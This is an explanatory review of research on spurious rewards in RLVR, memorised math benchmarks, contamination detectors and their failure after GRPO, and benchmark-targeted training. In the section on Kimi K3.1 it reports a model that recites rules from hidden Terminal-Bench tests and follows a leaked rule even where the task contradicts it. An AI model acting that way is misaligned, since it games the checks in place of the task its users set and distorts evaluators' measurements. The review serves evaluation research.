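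Shao and colleagues then re-tested two published methods that need almost no labelled data. One trains a model on its own majority answers, and the other trains it on a single example. Both improved Qwen models about as much as correct rewards did, but often failed to improve other models. Many papers on such methods had relied mainly or entirely on Qwen models, so their conclusions may reflect a peculiarity of that model family.

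### Amplifying what the model already does

Shao and colleagues think that training made the model's existing habits more frequent. The habit they studied most closely is code reasoning, in which the model writes a Python program in the middle of its solution. It can't run the program, so it writes out a predicted output. Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers on MATH-500 contained Python. Of those answers, 60.9% were right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share with Python to as much as 95.6%.

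A rough calculation shows how much this shift could explain. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, the model's score after training would have been

0.956 × 60.9% + 0.044 × 28.0% = 59.5%

which is a gain of 10 points, or about half of the 21.4. Even that may be too high, since the questions that the model first answered in words may have been harder. Shao and colleagues also followed individual questions through training. On average across the rewards, questions on which the model switched from words to code accounted for 58% of the improvement.

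Shao and colleagues tested the explanation by encouraging the model to use Python. When they made the untrained model start each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose by 15 points. The same opening lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had never used code on these questions, by 21.6 points. They also tried rewarding only answers that avoided Python. Format rewards then stopped working, but incorrect rewards raised the MATH-500 score as much as before. Other habits must therefore matter too, and Shao and colleagues suggest that one is repeating itself less.

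Shao and colleagues point to clipping as an explanation for how random rewards can favour any habit at all. Clipping is the term in GRPO that limits how far one update can move the model, and in their setup the limit is 20%. Suppose the model gave a certain word a probability p when it produced its attempts.

1. Once updates have raised the word's probability above 1.2p, further rewards no longer raise it, but penalties can still lower it.
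2. Once updates have lowered it below 0.8p, further penalties no longer lower it, but rewards can still raise it.
3. For a word that starts at 50%, the limits are 60% and 40%, and the two effects roughly cancel out.
4. For a word that starts at 85%, the upper limit would be 102%, which it can never reach. Only the lower limit has any effect, and it pushes the probability back up.

Over many updates, words that were already likely become more likely, regardless of the random rewards. When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance, although a few runs still improved by chance. They left the exact mechanism open in the first version of their paper, from June 2025. In the February 2026 revision, they give clipping as the main explanation and add that random rewards can produce large gains that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

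### Completing questions from memory

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen2.5 had memorized benchmark questions. It was trained on huge amounts of web text, which probably included GitHub pages with benchmark problems and their solutions. To test for memorization, they gave the model only the beginning of each question and had it generate the rest.

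One MATH-500 problem asks how many integers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, was given the opening words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It wrote the rest of the question exactly as it appears in the benchmark, then gave the right answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B, given the same words, instead made up a question about divisors.

In the table below, the first two columns of figures show how often each model completed a question word for word after seeing the first 60% of it. The other two show how often Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered correctly, averaged over 16 attempts, when it saw the whole question and when it saw only the first 40%.

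| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B completes question | Llama-3.1-8B completes question | Qwen answer right, whole question | Qwen answer right, first 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% | 68.5% | 31.0% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% | 49.5% | 37.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% | 18.3% | 14.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 6.9% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0% | 11.4% | 1.8% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 9.5% | 3.1% |

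The two AIME exams make the best comparison, because they have the same format and similar difficulty. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept about three quarters of its score after losing 60% of the text of every question. Nobody can solve a contest problem without knowing the question, so those answers almost certainly came from memory. On AIME 2025, which the model could not have seen, the same cut reduced the score to zero. The numbers are small, since 14.2% of 30 problems is about four, but the results on MATH-500 and 83 AMC problems follow the same pattern.

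A model can sometimes complete a question without having seen it, because contest questions often end in stock phrases. With 80% of each question visible, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 16.7% of AIME 2025 questions exactly, and Llama completed 10%. With 60% visible, both figures dropped to zero, so stock endings can't explain the 54.6% completion rate on MATH-500.

Newer Qwen models have the same problem. The base version of Qwen3-14B completed 43.6% of MATH-500 questions and a third of AIME 2024, but none of AIME 2025. After chat training, the same model completed only 7.4% of MATH-500, so a low completion rate doesn't prove that a model wasn't trained on the questions.

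### A test on new arithmetic problems

The audit shows that Qwen2.5's training data included MATH-500, but not that this is why random rewards worked. The model might instead be good enough at mathematics to benefit from almost any training. Wu and colleagues reasoned that, in that case, random rewards should also help on unpublished questions.

They wrote a generator, RandomCalculation, that produces such questions. It starts from whole numbers between 0 and 100 and from fractions, squares and cubes made out of them. To build a problem with a given number of steps, it picks two shorter expressions at random and joins them by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. One of the five-step problems is

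45² − (94/6) / ((76/4) / (19/5) − 35³) + 81²

and its answer is 8586.00036544592. There are 1,000 problems for each length from 1 to 20 steps.

A model almost never gets every decimal right, so a reward of 1 or 0 for an exact match would give it nothing to learn from. Wu and colleagues therefore gave partial credit. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the reward is

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

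where a is the model's answer and b the right one. If the right answer is 200, an answer of 200.4 earns about 0.80 and an answer of 210 earns 0.475.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others, once with five-step problems and once with ten-step ones. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually scored higher than the best of 16 attempts it made before this training. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought at most small gains, which faded when the problems had ten steps. Inverted rewards, which are higher the further an answer is from the truth, quickly ruined the model's performance. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not benefit from random or inverted rewards either, and even correct rewards did not raise its score above the best of its 16 attempts before training.

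Wu and colleagues also compared the model's answers before and after training. They used ROUGE-L, which scores from 0 to 1 how much wording two texts share in the same order. After training with random rewards, the similarity was 0.60 on MATH-500 and 0.25 on both kinds of arithmetic problem. They conclude that on MATH-500 the training mostly helped the model retrieve solutions it had already memorised. This evidence is weaker than the audit, because similarity on MATH-500 was almost as high, at 0.56, after training with correct rewards. High similarity may only mean that training changed little about how the model writes solutions to contest problems, which would fit the explanation based on habits just as well.

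The arithmetic test rules out the idea that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improves at every kind of mathematics whatever the reward. It also shows that RLVR with correct rewards can teach this model something it couldn't get from memory. But it doesn't distinguish between leaked answers and amplified habits as explanations, because the two tests differ in more than whether the questions were new. Choosing a good method helps on a contest problem, so a model that usually picks the right method can improve by picking it more often. A ten-step calculation offers little choice of method, and writing a Python program that will never run doesn't help with the decimals. Shao and colleagues' explanation therefore also predicts that random rewards will fail on RandomCalculation. The reward rule and the training problems also differed between the tests.

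A better test would use new contest problems of the same kind and difficulty as the old ones. The AIME results come closest to this. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 exam and at most 4.5 on the 2025 exam, which fits the idea that leaked questions contribute to the gains. But each exam has only 30 problems, so the standard error of a low score is about 5 points, and the difference is weak evidence.

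Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B still answered benchmark questions correctly when they changed the numbers, which it couldn't have done by reciting stored answers. But when they told the same problem as a different story, the model stopped using code. It seems to have learned to associate its methods with familiar wording, perhaps from the same web pages that leaked the questions. If so, its code reasoning would be partly a result of contamination.

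### Later evidence for and against each explanation

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the memorised answers inside the model by comparing the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that Shao and colleagues had trained on bad rewards. As training with incorrect rewards went on, Qwen gave more probability to the answers to MATH-500 questions and less to the full text. In Llama and OLMo, both probabilities fell.

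Yan and colleagues found that the model retrieved answers mainly in three of its middle layers. They then trained a small classifier to flag questions on which the model seemed to rely on memory, and weakened the relevant neurons for those questions only. They tested this on 128 MATH-500 questions that the model had got wrong before training and right afterwards. The classifier flagged 79 of them, and with the neurons weakened the model got 19 wrong again, so accuracy on the 128 questions fell from 100% to 85%. The classifier flagged no questions in AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, so those scores did not change.

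This only partly supports the contamination account, because 109 of the 128 new successes remained. Weakening a few neurons may not remove a memory completely, so more than 19 successes could have depended on leaked answers. But Yan and colleagues counted every question that went from wrong to right as leaked, which assumes much of what they wanted to show. They also treated MinervaMath, a set of university-level science problems, as contaminated, although Wu and colleagues' audit found almost no memorised questions there. On LiveMathBench, which Yan and colleagues considered clean, the score rose slightly, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They attributed this to better formatting or to abilities the model already had, which is close to what Shao and colleagues proposed.

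Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both accounts. They repeated the random-reward training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of words. They calculated that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping. The model often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it, the opposite of what Shao and colleagues saw. Results varied so much between runs that neither pattern is reliable. Chen and colleagues also cite Oertell and colleagues (2025), who found no consistent benefit from random rewards and attributed the reported gains to quirks of the algorithm and the evaluation.

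Chen and colleagues emphasise the model's initial strength instead of clipping. In a group of G attempts of which n are right, correct rewards would give the right attempts a total credit, measured against the group average, of n(G − n)/G. Random rewards misdirect exactly that amount on average. With 16 attempts, the loss is 4 when 8 are right and 1.75 when 14 are right, so a model that usually succeeds has less to lose. But since the loss equals all the useful credit, the formula explains only why random rewards do less harm to strong models, not why such models would improve.

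In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random-reward training without clipping, before the training collapsed. The model also improved with clipping. The effect is therefore not confined to Qwen. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence against contamination, but they also say that both the Llama base model and DeepSeek-R1 show signs of exposure to MATH-500. Their stronger evidence is that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also be contaminated, did not gain in the same way. However, Shao and colleagues did see that model improve, though more slowly.

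*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence that leaked questions don't fully explain the gains from random rewards. It used versions of OLMo 2 saved at different points in training. The word problems were in the style of a school arithmetic benchmark but newly generated, so the answers could not have leaked. At the end of the first training stage, when the model had read mostly web text, correct rewards raised its accuracy from 2.5% by an average of 79.5 points, while random rewards raised it by only 4.3. Early in the next stage, after the developers had added carefully chosen material closer to the tasks, random rewards alone raised accuracy from 13.5% by an average of 26.8 points.

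The gains were erratic. Four of the eight runs behind that average reached between 59% and 78% and account for most of it. Of the twelve versions from this later stage that Mao and colleagues tested, only three gained more than 10 points on average from random rewards, and one lost 11.8 points on average. This inconsistency may also be why Shao and colleagues saw so little improvement in OLMo.

In a further experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with meaningless strings of tokens but kept the instruction to solve the mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. The best of 32 runs still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy never rose above 23%. The model can't have learned any mathematics from nonsense questions, so training must have made it better at using abilities it already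 had. Mao and colleagues accept that the improvement may be as superficial as writing out answers more reliably.

The two main explanations overlap, because Wu and colleagues also use clipping to explain how random rewards could bring out stored answers. They differ from Shao and colleagues over what the training amplifies. Both explanations are probably partly right for MATH-500, but nobody has measured how much each contributes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, also considers the question open, because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. It reports that the studies do agree that a benchmark older than the model can make any reward look useful.

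Changes to the prompt may account for part of the puzzle without either explanation. Wu and colleagues got 72.2% on MATH-500 from the untrained model just by leaving out the chat template, slightly more than the 70.8% it reached after random-reward training. Shao's team reports in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that an irrelevant prompt added 19.4 points.

### Controls that researchers can use

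The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing each method on several model families and comparing it with a run on random or otherwise useless rewards, which acts like a placebo in a drug trial. In Shao and colleagues' results, correct rewards added 29.1 points on MATH-500 and random rewards added 21.4, so the correct answers contributed at most about 8 points more. Reporting only the 29.1-point gain would make the effect of correct answers look more than three times as large as measured. On AIME 2024, the difference between correct and random rewards was about 5 points.

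The random-reward control requires an extra training run, or several, because results vary so much between random-reward runs. It can also be too strict. If random and correct rewards both lead a model to use a good method more often, the improvement is useful even though the correct answers did not cause it. But a paper about a new reward needs to establish what that reward contributed, and the comparison shows this.

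Later studies of random rewards have adopted some of these habits. Chen and colleagues trained models from three families but still relied mainly on MATH-500. Yan and colleagues checked their results on AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench, and Mao and colleagues generated their own arithmetic problems. It is less clear how far researchers outside this debate have adopted them.

The simplest safeguard is still to test a model on questions newer than its training data, including the data for its base model. AIME 2025 was a clean test for Qwen2.5, but it may not be one for a model trained on web text from 2026.

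Some of the progress of 2025 still looks real when judged only on questions that could not have leaked. DeepScaleR descends from Qwen2.5-Math, and in Hochlehnert and colleagues' re-test it gained about as much on AIME 2025, which meets that condition, as on AIME 2024.

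## How contamination is detected and why detection fails

Wu and colleagues could tell that Qwen2.5 had memorised MATH-500 because it completed the questions word for word. Most contamination is harder to spot. Developers seldom publish their training data, so outsiders have to infer from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on a test, and most methods for doing so predate reasoning models.

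### How test questions get into training data

The simplest way for benchmark questions to enter training data is through a copied file, such as the GitHub pages that were probably the source of the questions in Qwen2.5's data. Forum threads and solution write-ups repeat the questions, so removing the original file is not enough. Paraphrases get past filters that look for runs of matching words. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites Yang and colleagues (2023), who raised a 13-billion-parameter model to GPT-4's level by training it on reworded test questions.

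Test questions can also enter the training data at later stages. A fine-tuning set may include them, or a developer may have one model write practice problems for another. If the first model has memorised the test, or is given test questions as examples, the problems it writes can include unintended close copies.

Angulo and colleagues sort contamination by the safeguards it gets past.

| Type | What reaches the model | What guards against it | What it gets past |
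|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The question itself, in any wording | Keeping the test private | Filters for matching words |
| Derivative | The documents behind the question | Questions that combine several sources | Keeping the test private |
| Temporal | The outcome that the question asks the model to predict | Questions about matters still open when the training data ends | Checks on the source documents |
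| Distributional | Many questions with the same pattern | Changing names, numbers and irrelevant details | Writing new questions after training |
| Acquired | The answer, which the model finds during the test | Cutting off the network and reading the logs | Every safeguard on training data |

One test for direct contamination is whether keeping the benchmark private would have prevented it. A paraphrase or synthetic copy of a test question counts as direct, because neither could exist if the question had stayed secret. Synthetic problems that only follow the same pattern as the test questions count as distributional contamination. A private test set therefore protects only against direct contamination, which is one of the five types.

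Whether earlier exposure counts as contamination also depends on what the score is meant to show. Training on published case reports gives a model an unfair advantage on a test of diagnosis from first principles, but not on a test of medical knowledge.

Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders check 38 documents, including developers' reports on their own models, for information about these safeguards. Only 5% of the documents fully described controls for direct contamination, and none covered all five types. The coders often disagreed, especially about when the acquired type applied, so the percentages are rough.

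### What detectors measure

A developer can search its own training data for test questions. Outsiders need indirect signs, and the most common is **unusually high probability**. A language model gives each token a probability, and tokens in text it has trained on tend to get higher ones. The basic detector takes the average log probability:

φ = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T) / T

where T is the number of tokens and p_t is the probability of token t given the tokens before it. Suppose a five-token sentence has probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.05. Its average is −0.76. A model that had memorised the sentence might give the surprising last token a probability of 0.6, which would raise the average to −0.26. A variant called Min-K% averages only the least likely tokens, usually the lowest 20%, because memory makes the most difference there.

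Some contamination detectors need token probabilities, which outsiders can always get from open models but often not from commercial ones. These detectors also raise false alarms, since plain or formulaic text gets a high probability even if the model has never seen it. Comparing the result with a second model's helps, but only if the second model was trained on similar data that didn't include the test.

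Wu and colleagues' audit checked for contamination by truncating questions and comparing the model's completions with the original text. This method needs only the model's output, but the audit showed that stock phrases can produce false matches and chat training can hide real ones.

Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, use a quiz that also needs only answers. The model sees an original test question among reworded versions and has to pick the exact wording. Models favour some answer positions, so the researchers first run the quiz without the original, then put the original in positions the model seldom picks. The contamination measure is

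κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is how often the model picks the original, and p_e is how often it picked that position when the original was absent. If these are 55% and 15%, κ is 0.47. A model could still score above zero without having seen the test if the original simply sounds more natural than the reworded versions.

**The change in probability when related examples are shown** is the basis of CoDeC, a method from Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*. For each item x in a dataset, the tester measures its average log probability twice, once alone and once after another item from the same dataset:

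Δ(x) = φ(x after another item) − φ(x alone)

The contamination score is the share of items for which Δ(x) is negative. An example usually helps with an unfamiliar dataset because it shows the model what the text is like, but with a memorised dataset it adds nothing new and can disrupt recall.

Zawalski and colleagues tested CoDeC on models whose training data is public. They compared detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen seen item than to an unseen one, so 50% is no better than guessing. For whole datasets, CoDeC reached 99.9%, while a detector based on average probability reached 75.7%. Fine-tuning a model on a dataset raised that dataset's CoDeC score above 90%.

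The score is harder to interpret in the middle of its range. Most unseen datasets score below 20%, but a very varied one can reach 60%, so Zawalski and colleagues recommend comparing several models and treating scores above 80% as a warning. A high score may also come from training on similar material without the test itself. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for Qwen3-4B of 45.9% on MATH, the larger set that MATH-500 comes from, and 28.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Pythia-1.4B, whose training data predates both benchmarks, scored 14.9% and 1.3%. The paper concludes that Qwen3-4B could solve much of MATH from memory. The comparison suggests exposure, but it can't distinguish training on copies of the test from training on large amounts of similar mathematics.

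### Ten detectors on contaminated reasoning models

Wang, Li and colleagues deliberately contaminated reasoning models to test whether detectors work on them (*On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, 2025, presented at ICLR 2026). They randomly split each of six mathematics and science benchmarks in half, trained on one half, and tested whether ten detectors could tell the halves apart. Most of the detectors used eight new answers that the model wrote to each question, because an outsider would not have the reasoning text used in training.

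The study's first stage turned a chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, into a reasoning model. The model learned to imitate 10,000 ordinary worked solutions, plus solutions to the leaked half of the benchmarks, each repeated three times. It was then trained on other questions with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The second stage further trained three finished reasoning models, using only leaked questions with worked solutions.

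The table gives each detector's AUROC, averaged over the six benchmarks and, in the last column, over the three models.

| Detector | What it measures | After imitation | After GRPO | Finished models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | Log probability divided by a reference model's | 89.1% | 80.1% | 58.7% |
| Loss | Average log probability | 75.5% | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Min-K% | The least likely 20% of tokens | 75.0% | 61.3% | 57.4% |
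| Max-K% | The most likely 20% of tokens | 69.8% | 52.4% | 56.1% |
| Ref | Log probability minus a reference model's | 65.5% | 60.1% | 51.8% |
| CDD | Similarity between the model's answers | 55.8% | 55.3% | 52.4% |
| Zlib | Log probability divided by compressed length | 53.4% | 48.1% | 49.0% |
| Verbatim | Completion of a truncated question | 52.8% | 52.2% | 52.9% |
| Neighbor | Change when the question is reworded | 50.7% | 50.4% | 49.3% |
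| Min-K%++ | Min-K% with standardised probabilities | 49.6% | 43.6% | 55.5% |

(For Ref after GRPO, the paper prints an average of 58.1%, but its six benchmark results average 60.1%.)

Five of the ten detectors performed close to chance even before reinforcement learning. Verbatim was further limited because reasoning models tend to start solving a truncated question instead of completing it. Wang and colleagues therefore had to show the models 80% of the text, which left little to recall.

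The other five detectors all got worse with GRPO. After a longer run of 156 steps, Loss, Min-K% and Max-K% did little better than guessing. LiRA still worked fairly well after the shorter run, so the paper's description of GRPO as concealing the evidence is too strong for that detector. But LiRA needs a reference model trained on similar data, which an outsider may not have.

Contamination raised the model's average score from 38.4% to 47.2% before GRPO, and after GRPO the model still scored about 5 points higher than a clean model with the same training. Four more rounds of imitation on clean data didn't hide the contamination. When the leaked questions appeared only during GRPO, they brought no benefit, with a score of 39.7% against 40.5% for clean training. That GRPO run was a single short pass, so it doesn't show that longer reinforcement learning on test questions would be harmless.

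### Why reinforcement learning weakens the signal

Loss and similar detectors rely on a gap between seen and unseen questions:

G = ℓ_unseen − ℓ_seen

where ℓ is the average negative log probability of the model's correct answers, so a lower value means more confidence. If ℓ is 0.45 for unseen questions and 0.30 for seen ones, the gap is 0.15. If training lowers these to 0.24 and 0.20, the gap shrinks to 0.04, although the model is now more confident about both.

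Wang and colleagues trace the shrinking gap to clipping, the same limit on GRPO updates that Shao and colleagues used to explain the gains from random rewards.

1. The model's correct answers to seen questions resemble each other. Its correct answers to unseen questions vary more, and some succeed by an unlikely path.
2. Without clipping, the unlikely successes also shape the update, so the model's answers to unseen questions stay varied.
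3. Clipping cuts out more of the influence of unlikely successes, which leaves the typical ones to steer the update.
4. The model therefore gains more confidence on unseen questions, where it had more room to gain, and the gap closes.

They tested this by switching clipping off. The Loss detector's AUROC, 75.5% before reinforcement learning, fell to 61.3% after ordinary GRPO but only to 73.3% after GRPO without clipping. They also tried RAFT, which trains the model to imitate its own correct answers. The AUROC was 77.5% after plain RAFT and 57.6% after RAFT with clipping.

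These results are better evidence than the accompanying proof, which assumes very small updates and training on the benchmark questions. However, Wang and colleagues ended a run early if the model collapsed. If models trained without clipping collapsed more often, they had less training in which to lose the signal.

In the second stage, the detectors failed even without reinforcement learning. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gained the most, with its average score rising from 48.4% to 60.1%. LiRA, the best detector, still averaged only 58.7% across the three models. Training on half of a benchmark had made the models almost as confident about the other half. Some of the gain may therefore be real learning, because worked solutions to some contest problems teach methods that help with others.

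CoDeC was not among the ten detectors, and it might do better here because it judges a dataset as a whole. When Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned a model on part of MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, CoDeC also gave a high contamination score to MMLU questions the model had not seen. But they tested CoDeC only on pretraining and fine-tuning, so how well it works after RLVR is unknown.

Contamination during reinforcement learning may need a different kind of detector, because pretraining and imitation directly raise the probability of the training text, while reinforcement learning rewards any successful answer. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) introduces a detector for this case called Self-Critique, along with a set of models contaminated only during reinforcement learning.

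### Base models that write out the test

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, November 2026) found contamination that could be detected without statistics. The researchers gave four open base models a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing after the answer. Some went on to produce other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, answered one school science question and then wrote 15 more in the order of the test file, 14 of them exact. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, it reproduced the misspelling "examble".

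A question counted as leaked only if the model reproduced all of its text, any answer options and the reference answer. By this rule, 96.3% of HumanEval leaked from ERNIE, 73.8% from Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base, 9.1% from DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and 6.7% from Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base. An exact match is strong evidence, but finding none proves little, since a model may have memorized a question without reproducing it in the test.

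Qin and colleagues then corrected the scores by marking every leaked question wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55 and DeepSeek's from 77.95 to 76.48, which moved ERNIE from first to last among the four models.

The corrected figure is a conservative floor, because the model could probably have solved some of the leaked questions without having seen them. The correction gives no credit for any of them. If a share L of the questions leaked, the score on the remaining questions is

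score on the rest = corrected score / (1 − L)

Applying this to ERNIE's four most heavily leaked benchmarks gives a very different picture.

| Benchmark | Leaked | ERNIE, original | ERNIE, corrected | ERNIE, on the rest | DeepSeek, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100% | 3.7% | 100% | 76.4% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97% | 95.8% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | 86% | 84.2% |
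| GPQA-Main | 34.6% | 59.2% | 32.8% | 50% | 50.9% |

ERNIE solved all six HumanEval problems that had not leaked, so its corrected score of 3.7% was the highest possible. On the other three benchmarks, it did about as well on the questions that had not leaked as DeepSeek did on the full test. Its fall to last place is therefore weak evidence about its ability. The remaining questions may be easier or harder than the leaked ones, though, and ERNIE may have seen some of them too.

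Undetected leaks can also make the corrected score too high. HumanEval+ uses the same problems as HumanEval, with more tests and partly different reference solutions. ERNIE reproduced the text of 98.8% of HumanEval+ problems but also matched the reference solution for only 6.1%, so its corrected score is still 78.7%. When Qin and colleagues counted a match on the question alone as a leak, ERNIE's overall average dropped from 68.55 to 60.93. The 68.55 is a lower bound only if the stricter rule, which requires both matches, caught every leak.

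DeepSeek's small correction is partly an artefact. WinoGrande, one of the 20 benchmarks, consists of pairs of sentences that differ by one word, so a model that sees one sentence can easily write the other. Qin and colleagues say that matches on this benchmark are not evidence of leakage, but they still deduct them. These matches account for about a third of the 1.5 points that DeepSeek lost.

### Hidden test rules in Kimi K3.1

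The clearest sign of leaked test material in a finished reasoning model comes from Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. Qin and colleagues describe a report by Schaeffer and Räuker of R40 Research, who ran the model on Terminal-Bench, where an agent carries out tasks by typing commands on a computer and tests hidden from the agent check the result. In 23.3% of its attempts, Kimi K3.1 listed rules from these tests as if they were part of its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When the researchers edited a task to contradict such a rule, Kimi K3.1 still followed the original rule.

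Qin and colleagues repeated the experiment with one attempt per task. During normal work, Kimi K3.1 mentioned apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks and Kimi K3 on 1. When they prompted the models to list their instructions, Kimi K3.1 mentioned such rules on 34 of 66 tasks and Kimi K3 on 6. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale and doesn't mention vocal ranges, yet Kimi K3.1 listed all four ranges that the hidden test checks.

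Some of these cases may be good guesses, since harmony textbooks give standard ranges for each voice, and another language model did the counting. But guessing doesn't explain why the model followed a rule that the task contradicted. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes the new model as Kimi K3 with further post-training, the stage that includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The hidden rules therefore probably entered at that stage. Nothing published so far shows how they got there or how much they raised the model's score.

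### Testing on new questions

Questions newer than the model remain the cleanest check, because they need no token probabilities or training data and reinforcement learning can't hide the result. MathArena, a project at ETH Zurich, runs models on mathematics competitions soon after they are held and flags any model released after the contest. It found strong signs of contamination in AIME 2024. LiveCodeBench dates its coding problems, so testers can plot a model's score by the month the problems were published. In LiveCodeBench's own tests, one DeepSeek coding model did much worse on problems published from about September 2023, while OpenAI's GPT models stayed fairly steady.

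A lower score on new questions may only mean that they are harder. A tester can correct for this with a second model that can't have seen the old questions:

excess drop = (old − new) for the suspect model − (old − new) for the comparison model

If the suspect model falls from 70% to 50% and the comparison model from 45% to 38%, the excess drop is 13 points. But new contests are small. AIME has 30 questions a year, so for a model scoring near 50%, the standard error of the change between two years is about 13 points. Comparing just two years can therefore reveal only massive contamination. Pooling several contests reduces this error.

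Altering old questions gives testers many more items. Kordjamshidi and colleagues changed amounts by up to 30% in a set of tax-law cases, and in some versions changed the tax rules too. A program that encodes the rules then calculated the new answers. Senatorov and colleagues redefined addition, subtraction, multiplication and division for each GSM8K problem. The new definitions make memorised answers useless but also make the problems harder, so a lower score doesn't show that the model had memorised the originals.

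Even a new exam can contain old problems. When MathArena published its first AIME 2025 results in February 2025, the machine learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos was surprised by how well very small models did. He searched the web for three of the problems and found an older near-copy of each, one on Quora and two on Mathematics Stack Exchange. The first problem asks for the sum of all bases b greater than 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base b, these numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7. Because 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, the number b + 7 must divide 56. The only bases greater than 9 that satisfy this are 21 and 49, so the answer is 70. A model that has seen this step in an older problem needs only simple arithmetic to finish.

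This overlap is closer to distributional contamination, in which a new question follows an old pattern. It is not direct contamination by Angulo and colleagues' rule, because keeping the exam secret could not have prevented it. The three problems could account for at most 10 percentage points of a score on the year's 30 problems, although a search for the other 27 might find more near-copies.

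## Training aimed at a benchmark without its questions

The near-copies of AIME problems that Papailiopoulos found were on the web by accident. A developer can create the same kind of overlap on purpose, without any test question leaking, by writing thousands of practice tasks in the style of a benchmark and training a model on them. Researchers call this benchmark-targeted training, or benchmaxxing. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* lists its usual forms as making similar examples, tuning the model to the answer format and guessing what the grader rewards.

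A developer can train a model for AIME without using the contest's questions. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so the developer could write 10,000 new problems with answers in that range and use them for reinforcement learning.

1. Some of the model's attempts end in an answer such as 37/6. In this collection a fraction is always wrong, so these attempts never earn a reward.
2. Attempts in which the model notices the fraction and starts again succeed more often, so training makes such restarts more common.
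3. The model also gets better at the algebra, counting and geometry that the contest favours.
4. Next year's AIME is new to everyone, but both changes raise the model's score on it.

Training for a benchmark whose answers are all whole numbers can improve a model's algebra, but it can also teach the model to avoid fractional answers. Better algebra would help an engineer with a real problem, but avoiding fractions would cause errors whenever the right answer is something like 37/6. The score doesn't show how much of the gain came from each. Using secret or new questions doesn't solve this if they keep the same format.

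Few people would call it cheating to train a model for a benchmark without using its questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) describes a related practice, in which developers add pretraining data relevant to a benchmark's task. The paper says that this still distorts comparisons between models, although it isn't malpractice as training on the test data would be. Students do much the same thing when they work through past papers, and an exam can allow for it if they have all had the same chance to practise. Developers, however, do different amounts of this training and seldom say how much.

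Training tasks that resemble a benchmark's are easy to produce once the benchmark is known. In May 2026 Meta released ProgramBench, in which an agent gets a compiled program that it can run but not read, along with the documentation, and has to write new code that behaves the same way. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* then offered 50 new tasks on the same premise. Vetto presents them as a fairer and more reliable test, but more tasks could be built the same way for training, and Vetto itself calls tasks of this kind valuable for RLVR because their many automatic checks give the model frequent feedback.

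### Two warnings from late 2025

Karpathy (2025) wrote in *2025 LLM Year in Review* that he had lost trust in benchmarks that year. He argues that benchmarks and RLVR both depend on checkable answers, so almost any benchmark can serve as a template for training tasks. He says that teams at the laboratories "inevitably" build training environments close to the benchmarks, and that their models' abilities then spike in those areas. "Training on the test set is a new art form," he wrote, meaning training near the test set more than on it. He also credits RLVR with most of the year's progress in capability, so he doesn't think the gains were fake, but he objects that they are largest on exactly the kinds of tasks that benchmarks test.

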